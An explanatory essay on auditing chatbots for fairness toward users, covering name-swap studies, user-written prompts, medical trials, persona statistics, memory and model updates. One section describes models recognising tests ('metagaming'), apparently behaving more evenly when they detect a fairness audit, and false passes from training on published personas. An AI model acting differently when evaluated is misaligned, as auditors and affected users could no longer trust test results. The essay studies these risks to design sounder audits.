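OpenAI has an advantage over outside researchers because it can test its models on messages that people actually sent. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) used 1.1 million prompts from ChatGPT subscribers. "First-person fairness" means fairness toward the user, rather than toward someone the model is asked to assess, such as a job applicant.

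The researchers took the first message of a conversation and generated new responses to it as if the user had a different name. The names suggested a man or a woman, or someone who was Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. Each question stays the same across names, as in a persona audit, but the mix of questions comes from real use. The researchers didn't replay whole conversations because a different first response might have led the user to write something else.

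GPT-4o then rated GPT-4o mini's responses on nine criteria, including accuracy. The ratings showed no statistically significant differences by gender or race. This is the closest the study came to testing correctness, but real messages have no answer key, so GPT-4o had to rely largely on its own knowledge. If it marked 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones as correct, a true accuracy gap of 2 points between groups would appear as a gap of 0.7 points.

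Most of the study concerned harmful stereotypes. The researchers gave GPT-4o two responses to the same message, without showing which name went with which, and had it judge whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a stereotype. Some pairs look stereotyped by chance, for example when the model suggests nursing to Mary and medicine to John but could equally have done the reverse. The researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes to correct for this, as a rerun baseline would.

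The net rate for gender was below 0.1% on random English messages for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2%. The newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender stereotypes but only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names, so the results on race are less certain.

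ChatGPT can store a user's name in its memory, or the user can enter it under "custom instructions". Stereotype rates were roughly twice as high with memory, although the same tasks produced the most stereotypes with both methods. The custom instructions came with a system message telling the model that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests and to mention it only when directly related. Audits that place a bare biography before a question omit this kind of instruction, so they may find larger effects than users of such a product would experience.

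OpenAI has continued to measure stereotypes in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the card for o3 and o4-mini (2025), it used more than 600 prompts that had produced especially biased responses from GPT-4o mini, and found that the two models scored about the same as the earlier o1. In the card for GPT-5.6 (2026), it used the same kind of test, in which the user says "Hi" and gives a name before making a request. In both cards, OpenAI divides the measured rate by ten because it expects ordinary messages to produce far less bias than these prompts. That factor may not suit newer models, whose most biased responses may come from different prompts.

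None of these tests measures how often users with different names get a correct answer. Eloundou and colleagues also point out that swapping names can't detect the effects of writing style or choice of topic. At the time of their study, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats, but to the user's writing in all of them. The messages they studied were all in English.

### When people write their own prompts

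Real users have to turn a problem into a prompt. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave people multiple-choice questions from MMLU on mathematics, physics and moral scenarios, and paid them a small bonus for each right answer. The participants had to consult a chatbot, either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, but could write whatever they liked to it.

A model's accuracy when answering alone did not predict people's accuracy with its help well. When the researchers gave the model the full question and let it answer freely, its average accuracy in a subject differed from its users' by 10 percentage points. When it could reply only with a letter, as in many benchmarks, the difference was 21 points. GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama when both answered alone, but its users were only 5 to 9 points more accurate than Llama's.

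Many of the errors began with the prompt. Only 34% of conversations resembled a benchmark, with the user entering the question nearly word for word, the model answering, and the user submitting that answer. Users working with GPT-4o sometimes got questions wrong that it had answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own. In those conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer 36% of the time, no clear answer 43% of the time, and a wrong answer 21% of the time. Users had often asked it a related but ambiguous question, such as a math problem with an essential detail missing.

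Two groups of users can therefore get different results from a model that treats identical text identically. Suppose a model answers 90% of complete questions correctly but only 60% when the user leaves out a detail. If group A leaves out a detail in 20% of conversations and group B does in 40%, their accuracies are 84% and 78%. An audit that gives every persona the complete question would miss this 6-point gap. Chang and colleagues compared models, not groups of users, so their study doesn't show whether such a difference exists.

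A medical trial found an even larger drop in performance between models alone and people using them. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as whether to call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models or, in a control group, whatever source they would normally use.

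| Who answered | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right course of action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| People using the models | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task. Simulated users did much better than real ones, naming a relevant condition about 61% of the time. Chang and colleagues likewise found that results from simulated users not yet trained on real conversations greatly overestimated how well people would do.

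Neither study tested whether the drop differs between groups. But in the medical trial, the model scored about 60 points higher alone than users did with its help, so a fairly small difference in how two groups describe symptoms or interpret advice could outweigh a 1-point gap in how the model treats them. An auditor can correctly report that the model is invariant while one group gets much less help from it.

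### No gap on the test, 3.3 points in use

Even if every user writes complete questions, the result depends on which questions they ask. Suppose that, compared with other users, a group loses 10 points of accuracy on one tenth of the test questions and gains 1.1 points on the rest. The gap on the whole test is

0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 1.1 = −0.01 points,

which is effectively zero. Now suppose that 40% of the questions this group really asks are of the first kind. Its gap is then

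0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 1.1 = −3.34 points.

The model behaves the same in both cases, and only the mix of questions has changed. More questions of the same kinds would only confirm that the gap on the test is zero.

The example is plausible because persona effects can be concentrated in particular subjects, as Claude 3 Opus's refusals were. Such refusals would have little effect on the score of a benchmark with few questions about reproductive health, but a group that often asks about it would notice them.

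An auditor could test each subject separately to look for the problem, but the subsets are small. In a test of 1,000 questions, 100 would be of the first kind. If 20% of those flip, the auditor has about a 63% chance of detecting the 10-point loss. If the test covers ten subjects of equal size and the auditor corrects for ten comparisons, the chance falls to about 30%.

If the auditor knows how often the group asks each kind of question, they can weight the test to match. The 100 questions of the first kind would count for 40% of the total instead of 10%, and the other 900 for 60%. This gives the right gap of 3.3 points, but less precisely. If the results vary about equally in both kinds of question, the weighted test of 1,000 questions is only as precise as an unweighted test of 500. It is better to choose the questions in the right proportions from the start.

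The auditor needs to weight the questions the same way for both personas. If the auditor compares each group on its own mix of questions, a group that asks harder ones will have lower accuracy even if the model ignores who is asking. That comparison measures how often each group gets a right answer, but not whether the model treats the groups differently.

### Personas, histories and conversations outside the test

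An audit also covers only some personas. Suppose an auditor draws 30 user profiles at random from a realistic population and finds no gap for any of them, using a test that would reliably detect one. By the rule of three, up to about 10% of that population could still be affected. Most audits don't draw profiles at random, so even this limit doesn't apply to them. They may also miss effects that appear only for a combination of traits.

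A short profile is also a poor substitute for an account that someone has used for years. Sun and colleagues found that models' factual accuracy fell as they saw more of a user's history, so a test with one line of memory may miss an effect that grows with the history. Wang, Ho and Koyejo give the example of an educational model that seems safe for children in an ordinary test but may become less factual or less safe as it accumulates memories of a particular child. An auditor can repeat the questions with histories of several lengths and check whether the gap widens as the histories get longer.

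Small gaps can also add up within a single conversation. Suppose a task takes five turns, one bad response ruins it, and the chance of a bad response is 2.0% per turn for A and 2.8% for B. The gap on a single turn is 0.8 points, which is within a 1-point margin. Over five turns, A succeeds 90.4% of the time and B 86.8%, a gap of 3.6 points. In real conversations, users sometimes notice and correct an error, so one bad response doesn't always ruin the task, but some groups may be better at noticing errors than others.

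### Updates and models that recognize the test

A pass applies to one version of a model, but providers keep changing the version behind a chatbot and generally don't disclose which one produced a given response. In the comparison of APIs and websites, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 17 points higher than GPT 5.3 Instant on the sycophancy test through the API. The two also differ in how much they reason, but the result shows how much behavior toward users can change between closely related products. An old audit is therefore weak evidence about a new version, and the provider has to repeat it after each significant update.

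Model updates during an audit can also distort its results. If the auditor tests persona A in March and persona B in May, a change to the model in April would look like an effect of the persona. Wang, Baumann and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem in their comparison of the API and website by preparing both versions of each question in advance and sending them within seconds of each other. A persona audit can do the same with all the persona versions of each question.

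The model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card describes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. OpenAI used another model to look for metagaming in GPT-5.6's written reasoning. Metagaming was very rare when GPT-5.6 continued conversations from real use, but considerably more common in some artificial tests, especially those with impossible coding tasks.

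The card does not report any persona tests. A biography followed by a multiple-choice question looks much more like a test than a normal conversation. A model that detected a fairness test might treat personas more evenly there than it does elsewhere. Reading the model's reasoning would reveal this only if the reasoning mentioned the test. A more direct check is to place the same questions in realistic conversations and see whether the gap in accuracy between personas changes.

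Training on the test could produce a false pass even without such recognition. Once a set of personas is public, a developer may use it to train or select models, deliberately or because the text ends up in the training data. The model could then learn to treat those biographies alike without becoming invariant for other users. Auditors can guard against this by writing a second set of biographies and questions and keeping it private. If the model passes on the published set but shows a gap on the private one, the published result is weak evidence of invariance.

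### Combining controlled tests with real use

Defenders of controlled tests can answer many of these objections by pointing out that real users with different backgrounds ask different questions in different ways. Only a test that changes the profile and nothing else can show that the profile caused a difference. The 800-person study kept the wording of the questions fixed, but the participants' accounts still differed in many ways besides their demographic group.

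The two approaches can be combined, as Eloundou and colleagues partly did by replaying real messages under different names. To test correctness, a provider could replay a sample of real factual questions under several profiles, using the product's memory feature. Experts would then grade only the pairs of answers that disagree, as in metamorphic testing.

The sample has to represent what each group asks, which is difficult. OpenAI tried to sort 11.4 million prompts into 66 common tasks, such as debugging code or giving medical advice, but only 30% fitted any of them. A provider also needs to know which group a user belongs to, and most users haven't said. Asking a sample of volunteers is more reliable than guessing from names, though volunteers may not be typical.

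Outside researchers can test the finished product only slowly. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid overloading the websites. At that rate, asking 4,500 questions under two personas would take about seven and a half days without a break, and reruns or more personas would multiply the time. The websites' terms of service may also forbid automated queries.

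The next step is to have real people from each group ask questions with known answers through their own accounts. Suppose each person asks 13 questions drawn at random from a large pool, and the model answers 90% correctly on average. If the model's underlying accuracy varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting a 3.3-point gap between groups with 80% power takes about 110 people per group. Detecting a 1-point gap takes about 1,200. If half the participants drop out, as in the 800-person study, researchers would need to start with about 2,400 people per group to detect the 1-point gap.

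Participants should also ask each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off, in random order. The repeats measure how much answers vary under the same setting, and comparing the two settings within each account shows the effect of memory. If the accuracy gap between two groups is 3 points with memory on and zero with it off, the likely cause is what the product has stored about its users. If the gap is 3 points in both conditions, the researchers should look at other differences between the accounts, such as subscription level. Participants would paste in identical questions, so neither result could come from differences in how they write.

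Much of this depends on access that only the companies can give. Wang, Ho and Koyejo ask them to provide anonymized user profiles, or synthetic ones with a similar distribution, and to explain how personalization works. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) also recommends that companies building products on these models disclose information about their users and personalization. OpenAI has published the system message it used for custom instructions, so outsiders can reproduce that part of ChatGPT through the API, but they could not do the same for its memory feature.
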